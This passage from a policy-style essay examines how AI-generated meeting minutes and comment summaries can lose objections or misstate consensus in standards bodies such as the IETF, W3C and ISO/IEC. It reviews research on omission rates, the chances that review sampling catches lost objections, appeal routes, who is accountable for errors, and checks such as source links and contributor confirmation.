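The time needed to check a summary for false statements depends mostly on the summary's length, but a reviewer checking for omissions has to read the whole source, however long it is. A one-page summary of 5,000 comments may contain 20 claims, which a reviewer could trace to their sources in an afternoon. If the comments average 100 words, reading all of them would take about 35 hours at 240 words a minute.

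An incomplete summary can also look complete. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), experts who assessed LLM answers about research papers judged that subtle omissions could be as harmful as major ones, because the answers still seemed informative enough. If a summary of the connector debate covers cost, size, compatibility and testing, a reader has little reason to suspect that a fifth topic is missing.

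In medicine, omissions seem to be the more common error as well. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a clinician review of nearly 13,000 AI-written sentences that found an omission rate of 3.45% and a fabrication rate of 1.47%. In *OmitEHR*, Lin (2026) used software to pick out possible omissions in AI summaries of 25 hospital admissions. Two clinicians reviewed these possible omissions, and each summary had an average of 5.6 that at least one clinician confirmed as meaningful. The counts depend on what the reviewers consider important enough to include, so they don't give an omission rate for standards minutes.

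How many omissions people catch is less certain. In the best test, reported in *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians compare medical records with AI summaries and highlight important sentences that were missing. In the 38 reviews they did without software assistance, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions on average and took about 11 minutes per document. One found 70%, another 63% and the third only 20%. Conditions were nearly ideal, since the clinicians had the source in front of them and knew they were looking for gaps. A chair skimming minutes may not have both advantages.

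One caveat to these figures is that the clinicians were co-authors, and another is that an LLM decided which missing sentences counted as omissions. Only about 15% of the sentences the clinicians highlighted were on the LLM's list. The clinicians may have highlighted too much, or the list may have been too short. A committee would have the same problem identifying omissions if its members disagreed about which remarks belonged in the minutes.

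*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects other published figures on human reviewers, some of which count against the argument that people find omissions harder to catch. The physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. They may not have checked either kind against the patient's record, in which case it would not have mattered that false statements are quicker to check. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words in reports caught an average of 62%, though a missing word often makes a sentence read oddly, which a missing objection does not. Omissions take more work to find, but it is not yet clear that people miss a larger share of them in practice.

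The difference is much clearer when an LLM does the reviewing. Fox and colleagues took accurate clinical notes and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. They had an LLM assess the notes against the transcripts, using eight simple sets of instructions. It rated the flawed copy below the accurate one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed, where guessing would give 50%. The LLM had to answer without reasoning first, so a current model given time to reason might do better.

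*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested whether open-weight LLMs could repair answer keys with planted errors. The two smaller models removed 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The largest restored 38% but also proposed more than five additions to each key that had nothing missing. A chair who asks a second LLM whether the minutes are complete could therefore get false reassurance or a long list of trivial gaps.

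Fox and colleagues also found that a partial omission can be harder to detect than a complete one. If a note still mentioned the removed fact somewhere else, even the best of the eight designs did little better than guessing. Standards records could easily have this problem. The minutes might mention the spark warning in the discussion but leave it off the list of unresolved issues. Anyone searching the minutes for "spark" would find the warning, but the chair working from the list would not know the issue was still open.

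### Overgeneralised claims and minority views

A summary can keep an objection but lose the details that make it convincing. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined whether LLMs broaden the conclusions of the research they summarise. They analysed 4,900 summaries, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*. They found that LLM summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalisation compared with summaries written by people, and that newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

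An odds ratio exaggerates the difference when the error is common. If 20% of the human summaries overgeneralised, the odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 4.85 would give about 55% for the LLMs, which is still nearly three times as many. Live Science reports that LLMs asked to be accurate were about twice as likely to overgeneralise as those asked for a simple summary. Peters and Chin-Yee tested models available by early 2025, and later ones may behave differently. But the effect of asking for accuracy is another reason to doubt that better instructions alone will fix a summary, as Eric Rescorla found with the IETF's minutes.

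Suppose a delegate reports that three of 20 connectors sparked at currents above 30 amps. An LLM might shorten this to "connectors spark under load". The summary looks stronger than the original but is easier to dismiss, because a manufacturer can show a connector working at 10 amps, and the chair may then record the objection as answered. A reviewer who remembers only that somebody complained about sparks would probably accept the summary.

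AI summaries can also underrepresent minority opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested LLMs on summarising 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the LLMs tested, scores were lower for participants who thought their opinion differed from most people's, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

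The researchers also used software to find unusual opinions, whether or not the people who wrote them thought them unusual. The average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

The gaps are small, and the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48). But the averages don't show how the loss was spread across minority opinions. An average gap of 0.05 could mean that each one lost a little detail, which a standards body could accept. It could also mean that one in 20 disappeared while the rest were represented as well as anyone's, and a missing opinion could be an objection the body has to answer.

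Some systems follow the majority by design. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) instructs an LLM to write a "consensus view" by labelling each opinion as agreeing, disagreeing or unclear, and to conclude "agree" if more than half agree. The LLM is also told to include the substantive arguments from all valid opinions, so a dissenting argument might survive in the text. For the 40 comments on the connector, 39 in favour and one warning about sparks, the verdict would still be "agree". This may suit democratic opinion-gathering, but a count cannot establish consensus in the sense that ISO and the IETF use the word.

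### Why average agreement is the wrong test

Suppose an AI tool labels 200 comments on the connector. It gives 199 of them exactly the right themes but misses the theme of a sustained objection about sparks, the only comment that could stop the draft. The 199 comments score 1 each and the objection scores 0, so the mean F1 is 199/200, or 0.995, which is far above any score that Consult has reported.

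A second tool finds the right theme for all 200 comments but adds an unnecessary one to each. If each comment should have only one theme, its mean F1 is about 0.67. The committee would waste some time on the extra labels, but the objection would reach the people who have to answer it. A standards committee should prefer the second tool, although its score is much lower.

Average agreement is a sensible measure for a government department that wants to know how many people mentioned cost, because one mislabelled response in 200 hardly changes the count. It doesn't work for consensus because it weights every comment equally, while under the consensus procedure a sustained objection counts for far more than another message of support.

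Adding human reviewers wouldn't correct this. If five people all missed the objection, they would agree with each other and with the tool, and the average would rise to 1. The more relevant figure is the share of sustained objections that reach the committee with their reasons intact, which here is zero out of one for the first tool and one out of one for the second.

### What a random check would find

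Reviewers faced with thousands of comments may check only a random sample. Suppose there are 5,000 comments, an AI tool has lost five objections, and a reviewer checks a random 300 against their labels. The sample covers 6% of the comments, so each lost objection has a 94% chance of falling outside it. The reviewer has about a 73% chance (0.94⁵) of missing all five.

Larger samples help, but finding one lost objection is much easier than finding all of them. The times below assume 23 seconds per comment, the pace of the Scottish officials who checked Consult's labels.

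| Comments checked | Chance of finding at least one of the five | Chance of finding all five | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 27% | less than 0.001% | 2 hours |
| 1,000 | 67% | 0.03% | 6 hours |
| 2,250 | 95% | 2% | 14 hours |
| 4,950 | over 99.9% | 95% | 32 hours |

Finding one lost objection is still useful because it shows that the labels need a fuller check. A sample with no errors is harder to interpret. If 1% of all the labels were wrong, a sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, a sample with no errors is therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly 1%, or about 50 of the 5,000 comments, and any of those mislabeled comments might be an objection.

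These figures hold only if the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If reviewers notice only half, as the clinicians did with omissions, the chance of finding at least one of the five lost objections falls from 27% to about 14%. A sample in which they found no errors would then be compatible with about 100 wrong labels overall. Reviewers may well do better, since checking one short comment is easier than comparing a medical record with its summary. But a reviewer who sees the tool's label first may do worse than one who reads the comment first.

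### People leave things out too

None of this shows that a committee would be better off without AI. The people who now write minutes and sort comments have many of the same problems, and their work rarely gets this much scrutiny.

Fox and colleagues originally hoped to judge AI notes against notes written by clinicians. An AI audit compared 98 of the clinicians' notes with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, averaging about 11 per note in one collection and seven in the other. Missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies in the first collection. The audit was strict, and a good note can omit facts on purpose. Still, a test that treats human notes as correct would often penalise an AI summary for being more complete.

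In the study of emergency discharge notes, researchers found six omissions in the 50 AI drafts, then checked the notes six physicians had written by hand for the same cases. In 21 of the 36 handwritten notes (58%), the physician had left out the same item. The researchers inferred that most of the missing items weren't important. That is plausible in routine medicine, but a standards committee should be careful with the argument, because an objection may seem unimportant to everyone except the person who raised it.

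Experts reading research papers also left things out. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared LLMs' long answers about cancer research papers with experts' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated or distorted nothing in 75 answers, and its omissions were numerous but mostly minor. It also made 51 points that the experts had not made, all of them supported by the papers.

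Schroeder and colleagues also found low to medium agreement, depending on the label, among people who labelled the quotes unaided. Ambiguous labels must therefore explain some of the difference between people and GPT-4. People also get tired or lose their place, which probably explains why policy advisers skipped some responses in an early test of Consult.

A current LLM working from a good transcript may well produce fewer errors than the volunteers who take the IETF's minutes, even if nobody reviews its work. It would probably fabricate less than the models in many of these experiments. It is harder to say whether it would leave out fewer objections, because a model that fabricates less doesn't necessarily omit less, as Gemini's answers showed.

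### What would settle the comparison

A fair test would compare three ways of producing records from the same meetings and comments: volunteers or staff working as they do now, an LLM without review, and an LLM whose output a chair or secretary reviews in the time they would really have. Judges who didn't know which method had produced a record would check it against the recording or the original comments.

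An evaluation of human review would need to count the sustained objections that remained in the record with their reasons intact, false reports of consensus, wrong attributions and the hours people spent. Someone would first have to decide which objections count, using written criteria. When Fox and colleagues had two LLMs grade the importance of medical details without such criteria, agreement between the models was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.18). With a written rubric and a different pair of LLMs, it was 0.66. The people who raised the objections should also say whether the record represents them fairly, since they know what they meant.

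The test would need far more objections than one committee produces. If a method preserved all of the first 59 objections tested, we could conclude with 95% confidence that it preserves at least 95% of all such objections, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A study comparing two methods would need about 435 objections per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if one preserves 90% of objections and the other 95%. Testing both methods on the same objections would probably reduce that number. Using several objections from the same meeting would raise it if one bad recording could spoil more than one of them.

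ISO and IEC committees would find this difficult, because they must destroy recordings once they approve the minutes. The IETF is a better place to start. It publishes videos of its sessions, many sessions have both human and AI-generated minutes, and the mailing lists often show whether an objection was still open after the meeting. Researchers could also run newer LLMs on the same sessions without waiting for participants to raise another 435 objections.

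## Who answers for an error

Even a well-tested process will sometimes lose an objection. The person who raised it then needs to know whom to ask for a correction and how long they have.

Suppose a group is designing the format in which home battery chargers report faults. At a meeting, an engineer objects that the format has no field for the connector's temperature, so a charger couldn't warn anyone that its connector was overheating. The chair says the discussion will continue. An LLM then writes in the minutes that the group reached consensus on the format as it stands. The chair skims the minutes, the group accepts them, and the format moves to the next stage.

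The engineer's options depend on which standards body this happened in. The table compares the rules in *Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), W3C's process document (2023) and the ISO/IEC Directives.

| | IETF | W3C | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to check | The chair, who must supply accurate minutes | The chair, who must ensure the group considers every legitimate objection | The secretary, who writes the minutes, and the chair, who must see that all views are summarised |
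| Who can appeal | Anyone | Anyone | A National Body |
| Where to start | The chair | W3C's staff | The secretary, while the minutes are still open to comment |
| Time limit | Two months after the decision becomes public | No fixed number of days | Four weeks to comment on the minutes, eight weeks to appeal |
| What an appeal can achieve | The IAB can annul an IESG decision | A council can cancel the decision | A higher body can reconsider the decision |

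### At the IETF

The chair can ask someone else to write the minutes but remains responsible for them. In their draft revision of the working group rules, Salz and colleagues add that appointing a secretary or other helper doesn't diminish the chair's responsibility. It would be odd if using an LLM diminished it.

IETF groups don't formally approve minutes, so in this example "approval" only means that nobody complained. But participants on the mailing list still have to review a new decision from a meeting. During that review, the engineer can reply, "I objected to this, and the chair said we would continue." That one message could stop the error without an appeal.

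The chair may also have a second record to compare with the minutes. Bradner's 1998 rules require the chair to email the area director a report of about one paragraph immediately after each session. A report that mentions an open dispute is good evidence that the minutes are wrong if the chair wrote it from memory, but much weaker evidence if the chair copied it from the LLM's summary.

If the chair won't correct the mistake, the engineer can go to the area director, then to the IESG and finally to the IAB. Bradner allows people to dispute a working group's recommendation by arguing either that the group didn't adequately consider their own views or that it made a technical mistake serious enough to jeopardise the result. The engineer could use either argument. A bystander who noticed the missing objection would have trouble with the first, because the lost views belonged to somebody else.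 The bystander would have to argue that the format needs a temperature field, or wait and challenge the IESG's approval as a failure of procedure.

The two months start when the decision becomes public, even if the engineer hasn't noticed it. It is unclear which event made this decision public, because the chair never declared consensus at the meeting. If the minutes appear on March 15 and the chair first relies on them in a message on April 20, the deadline could be May 15 or June 20. A cautious objector would assume the earlier date.

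The IESG (2025) and the IAB also require an appeal to identify the decision, the grounds and the remedy sought. It can link to IETF websites and to outside services that the IETF or the group has agreed to use, such as YouTube. Anything on another website counts only as background, so an engineer with a privately made transcript should quote the chair's words in the appeal itself. The IESG won't process any part of an appeal that contains a legal claim, and it tells complainants to avoid speculating about people's intentions. The IAB won't process "egregiously verbose" appeals, which is a risk for anyone who asks an LLM to write one. A complainant whose appeal fails these tests can submit a new version until the original deadline or 14 days after the response, whichever is later.

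If the IAB annuls an IESG decision, the situation returns to what it was before. The IAB can't make the IESG's decision for it, so it couldn't add the temperature field. Errors are harder to correct after publication. Under the 1996 rules, a corrected document gets a new RFC number, and the IESG can reclassify an obsolete standard as "Historic", but neither step updates the chargers that people have already bought.

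The IETF's July 2026 draft, *Requiring Support for Appeals*, would make it harder to reach the last two stages. An appeal to the IESG or IAB would need three active participants who agree that the matter deserves review, even if they disagree with the appellant. The aim is to prevent abuse, and complaints to chairs and area directors would need no supporters. But few other people know about a missing objection, so the engineer might have to find three people willing to watch the recording. The rules may change in other ways too. The replacement for the 1996 rules was in working group last call in July 2026, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*.

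### At W3C

The same minutes would contain a more basic error at W3C, which defines consensus more strictly than the other two. Consensus there requires that a substantial number of people support the decision and that nobody in the group sustains an objection. If the engineer maintains the objection, the group does not have consensus. The chair may still record a decision once the group has duly considered the dissenters' concerns, but the minutes should report it as a decision with dissent.

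The easiest remedy is to ask the chair to reopen the decision. W3C lets chairs do this when they receive new information, including emails from people who missed the meeting or chose not to speak. An email saying the minutes are wrong would presumably qualify. The chair can refuse, but must record any reopening if a participant asks.

Otherwise, anyone, including people whose employers aren't members, can register a Formal Objection with W3C's staff. The objection must identify the decision and give reasons. The staff have up to 90 days to look for a compromise before they must start forming a council, drawn from the Advisory Board and W3C's Technical Architecture Group. The council should convene within 45 days, and if it hasn't decided after another 45, its chair must report the delay to W3C's members. The engineer could therefore wait 180 days before anyone had to explain why there was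 no answer. W3C (2025) has since adopted a new edition of the process, so an objector should check the current limits.

Delay does less harm here than it might elsewhere, because a group must address Formal Objections to a technical document before asking to advance it. If the council upholds the objection, it overturns the original decision, and the group may develop a new proposal. The council can suggest a temperature field but can't impose one. If W3C has already published the document, the council should suggest how to limit the damage, but this gives the staff no new power to "unpublish" anything.

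An objection based only on the false minutes might fail. W3C's guide to Formal Objections describes breaches of process as quite serious, but doesn't require the council to uphold every objection based on one. Under the guide, objectors are also expected to make a convincing case themselves. The engineer should explain both what the minutes got wrong and why the format needs a temperature field.

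### At ISO or IEC

At ISO or IEC, the easiest remedy is to comment on the minutes while the secretary can still replay the recording to settle the dispute. If the secretary takes the full four weeks to circulate the minutes, committee members have until April 26 to comment. That is also the last day to appeal against a decision made at the meeting. Once the committee approves the minutes, the recording will probably be gone.

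The engineer can't appeal alone, because the right belongs to the National Body, which may have other priorities or may not want a public dispute over one field. In editions of the Directives before 2026, an appeal against a subcommittee went to its parent committee, and an appeal against a committee went to the technical management board. While an appeal was pending, work on the document continued through the final vote. If the 2026 edition keeps this arrangement, an appeal wouldn't stop the document the way a W3C objection can.

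The later ballot gives the National Body another chance to object. It has twelve weeks to vote and can reject the draft, explaining that a charger needs to report overheating. The committee must respond to that comment regardless of the minutes. The false minutes could still do harm, because other delegations may have read that everyone was satisfied and may wonder why one country has changed its mind.

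### Who could have prevented it

The rules give the chair or secretary most of the responsibility. That seems fair for this error, because the chair knew the discussion was unfinished and could have caught the mistake by reading one sentence. It would be less fair if the LLM had left one objection out of a summary of 300 comments, because the chair would have had to read all of them to notice the omission.

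Sometimes the chair submits AI-written text, and sometimes a volunteer does. A volunteer who submits AI-written minutes without reading them has done a poor job, but can't make them official alone. The chair also had a duty to check the minutes, so the chair can't reasonably blame the volunteer for an error in them.

The group's responsibility is weaker still. Its approval makes the minutes official, but silence from 30 members doesn't mean that they all checked them. Some missed the meeting, and others will have assumed that the objector would speak up if anything was wrong. It is reasonable to expect members to check how the minutes report their own remarks, but not to hold them all responsible for how they report someone else's.

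The secretariat that licensed the tool may not have been at the meeting, but it chose the product and can test it, change its instructions or switch it off. IEC and ISO's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives people who use their own tools "complete responsibility" for the risks. It is less clear about tools that the central offices supply, though those offices are to help committees ensure that any training data has been screened for bias. It also lists accountability as a principle, explaining that decisions made with AI need adequate governance and controls, but doesn't name anyone who answers for a central tool's error rate.

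The vendor is furthest from the mistake, because it doesn't know what happened at the meeting and has no contract with the engineer. But it can improve the model, and it may see similar failures across many customers. The secretariat does have a contract with the vendor, so it could ask for test results, notice of model changes and help with recurring faults. Identifying the vendor can take some care. In its official record for Consult, DSIT says that no external supplier is involved, because a government team built the tool, but the underlying model is OpenAI's and runs on Microsoft's cloud.

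### Is each individual responsible for their output?

The W3C Advisory Board says that "each individual is responsible for their own output", whether or not they used an LLM. This is a good rule for a signed contribution. If an engineer posts an AI-written proposal with an invented test result, readers know whom to ask about it. The engineer chose to use the tool, saw the text before sending it and can withdraw it. The rule also stops people from using the LLM as an excuse.

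Making each user answer for errors works less well when a secretariat supplies the same tool to everyone, because each user may see too few errors to notice a fault that would be obvious across the organisation. Suppose a tool falsely reports consensus in one meeting out of 50. The IETF has more than 100 working groups and holds three main meetings a year. If 100 groups each meet three times a year, the tool will produce about six false reports a year, but a chair who sees only one group's minutes will encounter one about every 17 years. Each chair could correct every mistake they saw without anyone learning that the tool had a persistent fault.

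Sorting comments has the same problem. An official who changes one of Consult's "No Reason Given" labels can't tell from that one response whether the tool often makes this mistake. Scottish officials saw the pattern only after six of them had checked every response and the evaluators had added up the changes.

Responsibility should therefore be divided according to what each party can see. The chair or secretary should answer for the particular record and correct it promptly. The secretariat should answer for the tool by collecting corrections from all its committees and acting on patterns in them. The feedback that IEC and ISO already ask for could be used for this. DSIT goes further and names the director of the team that built Consult as the tool's senior responsible owner. This identifies who should explain why the tool keeps making the same mistake, though it doesn't tell a respondent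 who mislabelled their answer.

### "No decisions are made by the tool"

The same record states, "No decisions are made by the tool, so no appeals process exists." People who want to challenge how a department handled their response must go to that department, and each department will deal with challenges in its own way under existing guidance.

A reasonable argument for this is that an appeal challenges a decision, and Consult only suggests themes and labels. Officials can edit all of them and should check the results before using them in a report. Ministers then decide on the policy. A separate appeal against the software could leave people arguing about a label that didn't affect the outcome, while the department could still correct any label that did. The record also dates from May 2025, when Consult had not yet been deployed and had only a few test users.

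Even when a person makes the policy decision, a classification can influence it by determining what people read. DSIT says that Consult gives officials a clear view of which responses they need to explore further. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 responses warn about overheating, and the tool labels 18 of them "safety". The officials read those 18 closely and skim the rest. They are free to consider the other two warnings but don't know they exist, so those warnings are disregarded without anyone having decided to disregard them.

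The respondents can't easily help find errors, because they don't normally see the labels given to their responses. A department's complaints process is of little use to them if they don't know that something went wrong. A participant in American rule-making can at least compare a comment with the agency's published reply and take the agency to court, and an IETF participant can read the minutes.

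DSIT recognises part of the problem. Its record mentions unresolved legal concerns about using AI while ensuring that officials appropriately read and consider all responses. The AI agreed with a senior adviser about 95% of the time on whether a response answered the question at all, and it counted responses as relevant more readily than people did. DSIT rightly considers this the safer error, since wrongly dismissing a relevant answer is worse than keeping an irrelevant one. In reasoning this way, DSIT accepts that labels have consequences before anyone makes a formal decision.

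Consult probably doesn't need a tribunal, but the fact that it makes no final decision doesn't justify having no way to correct its labels. A wrong label matters little if officials read every response in full, as they did for some smaller consultations. When they read less, they depend more on the labels to know what respondents said.

### The moral crumple zone

Naming a responsible person can also protect everyone else. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can play a similar part, taking the blame for a failure despite having had limited control over the system. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

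One of Elish's examples is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly and stalled the aircraft. Automation contributed to their mistakes by leaving them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, then returning control to them at a very difficult moment. Blaming only the pilots overlooks what the airline and the manufacturer could have changed.

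An IETF chair could end up in a similar position. Suppose the IETF started generating minutes for every session and publishing them unless the chair objected within two days. A volunteer chair with a full-time job might not have time to watch a two-hour recording. If the minutes omitted an objection, the IETF could correctly say that the chair had been responsible for checking them, even though it had designed a check that it should have expected to fail.

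One objection is that this idea can excuse people who deserve blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety operator was streaming a television show. Investigators criticised Uber's safety practices, but the operator's job was to watch the road. Likewise, an ISO secretary who has the recording and four weeks to prepare the minutes can't blame the LLM for a false report of consensus that one careful reading would have caught.

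In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias warned of a "responsibility gap", in which machines that learn behave in ways that nobody can fairly be blamed for. Naming a chair or secretary as responsible at least gives the objector somebody to ask. People may also blame the AI too readily. In *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (2020), Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung tested a messaging app that suggested replies. When conversations went badly, participants assigned some of the responsibility to the AI and less to the other person. A chair might therefore escape blame for careless minutes because everyone knows an LLM wrote them.

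These objections don't refute Elish, who was describing how people misplace blame, not arguing that operators are always innocent. They suggest looking at what the reviewer was able to do. It is fair to hold chairs responsible if they had the recording, enough time and the option to reject the tool's output. If they had none of these, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set up the process.

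### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" to disclose that they did so. This duty doesn't apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act set August 2, 2026, as the date from which Article 50 applies.

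The Act can cover organisations based elsewhere if people use the AI system's output in the EU, so a standards body in Geneva or the United States wouldn't necessarily be exempt. Whether Article 50 applies to a document depends mainly on whether it was published to inform the public. ISO and IEC circulate minutes within a committee, which probably doesn't count. An EU government's report on a public consultation is much more likely to qualify.

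The IETF's minutes are a borderline case. Anyone can read them, and decisions about internet security can be matters of public interest, but the minutes are mainly a record for participants. Published standards are also a borderline case because they mostly specify what engineers should build, although a standard that supports EU safety law has a stronger connection to the public interest. Assuming that all standards work is covered, or that all of it is exempt, would be risky.

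Even where Article 50 applies, the exemption wouldn't guarantee that anyone had caught the false consensus. The article doesn't specify how thorough the review must be or require the reviewer to compare minutes with a recording. A chair who read the text quickly and took responsibility for publishing it might satisfy the exemption, and readers would have no label warning them that an LLM wrote it. The requirement for editorial responsibility is more useful to the engineer, because somebody has to accept responsibility for the text before the body can publish it without a label.

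## Checks that have been proposed or tried

Somebody has to notice an error in a record before the person responsible can correct it. The table compares five checks that a standards body could use to find mistakes before people rely on them. It leaves out disclosure rules, because knowing that AI wrote the minutes only gives readers a reason to be careful.

| Check | Catches best | Tends to miss | Main cost | Where people have tried it |
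|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links from each summary sentence to its source comments | Invented or distorted points | Comments that no sentence mentions | A few minutes per sentence | Partly, in the Department for Transport's CAT |
| Separate human and AI readings, compared afterwards | Points that only one of them noticed | Points that both missed | A full human reading | Reviews of health research |
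| People read every objection and AI sorts the rest | Objections that a summary would distort | Objections filed as something else | Grows with the number of objections | Partly, at the Independent Water Commission |
| Random audits with a published error rate | Faults that recur across committees | Most individual lost objections | A fixed number of hours per audit | One-off evaluations of UK tools |
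| Each contributor confirms their own entry | Omissions and distortions of that person's point | Errors affecting people who don't reply | Contributors' time | Partly, at API and in online experiments |

### Links back to the comments

Suppose a summary lists three delegations as having asked for test data on the connector, with links to comments 14, 88 and 203. A reviewer can open all three in a couple of minutes. If the LLM invented one of the requests, its link will lead to a comment about something else.

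The reviewer could follow every link and still miss comment 412, which no sentence cites. Ordinary software can list the comments that no sentence links to, and someone can then read them. This won't catch every omission, because the LLM might link comment 412 to a sentence about cost and leave out its warning about sparks.

Links are less practical when one sentence draws on hundreds of comments. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, ask how anyone could tell whether a statement summarising 1,000 opinions was based on invented ones. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, writing a statement for each group, and then merging the statements in two more stages. People could inspect the text at every stage, and ten opinions are easy to check. But points could be lost at each stage. If each of the three stages kept 90%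 of objections, only 73% would reach the final statement.

### Comparing separate readings

Researchers who review medical evidence have a problem similar to that of a committee sorting comments. They screen large numbers of abstracts for relevant studies, and missing one can change the conclusion. Traditionally two people screen each abstract, but rapid reviews often use one. A randomised trial found that a single reader missed 13% of relevant studies, according to *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of health research. The paper encourages using AI as a second reader when a team has only one person available, but forbids fully automating any step.

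Gartlehner and colleagues cite a review in which AI tools made wrong inclusion decisions 0% to 29% of the time, with a median of 10%. The median error rate for extracting data from studies was 14%, though Gartlehner and colleagues also report that up to half of the data elements people extract contain errors.

If a person and an LLM read the same comments and independently miss 13% and 10% of the objections, they will both miss only 1.3%. The true figure would probably be higher because they will have trouble with some of the same badly written comments. The person also has to record an answer before seeing the LLM's, as Chris Lemmons did with his notes at the IETF, or the two readings won't be independent. The check takes a lot of work because someone still has to read everything.

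### Reading every objection

A less labor-intensive arrangement is for people to read every objection in full and let AI sort the rest. The Independent Water Commission did something similar when its experts read the long submissions and left much of the remaining sorting to Consult.

It is hard to decide which comments are objections. If an LLM decides, it may miss an objection in a comment that otherwise supports the draft. Letting contributors decide is safer, perhaps by ticking a box that means "please answer this before the draft goes ahead". Some people would tick it for trivial points, but reading a trivial comment takes the committee only a minute or two.

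### Audits with a published error rate

A secretariat could also have people check a random sample of AI-produced records from all its committees against the sources every few months, and publish the error rate. This would reveal faults that each chair sees too rarely to recognise, although a small sample would probably miss any particular lost objection.

The UK government has published error figures for Consult and CAT, but they come from individual evaluations rather than regular audits. It is hard to find a standards body that publishes any error figures. A useful audit would report lost objections separately from minor errors such as misspelled names.

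### The Habermas Machine

A committee could also show every contributor how it recorded their comments and ask whether the entries are right, since objectors are well placed to notice an omission. API already does part of this by telling commenters in writing what it did with their comments.

The largest related experiment used the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person had five minutes to write a private opinion, which averaged 65 words.

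One LLM then wrote many possible statements of the group's common ground. A second LLM predicted how each member would rank them, and the system treated these predicted rankings as votes to select among the statements. Members ranked the statements it returned, and each privately wrote a criticism of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write new versions, which the members also ranked. Finally, they chose between the original winner and the revised one. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

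In the three main sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it because it came last, or because they had put more work into it. To test this, the researchers ran another 50 groups in which members wrote criticisms but the system wrote some of the revisions without using them. Members ranked the revisions that used their criticisms above those that didn't. This is good evidence that asking people what is wrong with a summary can improve it, at least in their own opinion.

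In another experiment, the researchers randomly chose one person in each of 75 six-person groups to act as a mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they received some training and were offered a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. A separate set of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The findings on fairness and minority views matter more to a standards committee than the groups' preference for the AI's statements.

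The criticisms did help minorities on one measure. Software placed each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreeing to agreeing with the proposal, and the researchers estimated how much weight the statements gave each side. Minorities averaged 29% of the members and had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, which rose to 0.36 after revision. But the scale measures only a statement's general position, so it can't be used to check whether a particular argument was kept. A statement about the connector could move closer to the opponents' position by sounding more cautious, without mentioning sparks.

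Discussion through the AI also brought people closer together. The larger side's lead over the smaller side grew by about eight percentage points. In the first set of groups, unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read each other's opinions showed no such change. Tessler and colleagues replicated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population.

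### Endorsing a statement and resolving an objection

Suppose the Habermas Machine produces this statement for a group discussing the connector: "We support the design and agree that safety must remain a priority." The engineer who saw the connector spark might agree with every word and rank the statement above the alternatives. The group would still have no test data and no explanation of why it didn't need any.

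Endorsement measures how much someone likes a text, often compared with other texts. To resolve an objection, a committee has to address the reasons for it, either by changing the design or by explaining why it won't. A statement can win a ranked election even if one member ranks it last, but in a consensus process the committee would still have to answer that member's objection.

Tessler and colleagues recognise that people who still disagree may endorse a statement because the process was fair, and call this "settled disagreement". In a third of the rounds, participants said at the end that their original opinion expressed their current view better than the final group statement did. A committee that kept only the group statement would therefore lose many people's actual positions, even if most people had liked the statement.

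Standards bodies should ask contributors separately whether their point was recorded correctly and whether it has been answered. A contributor who says yes to the first question and no to the second still has an open objection. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments weren't asked either question directly, so the experiments are better evidence for using feedback than for the claim that confirmation would preserve objections.

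### Criticism and follow-up work

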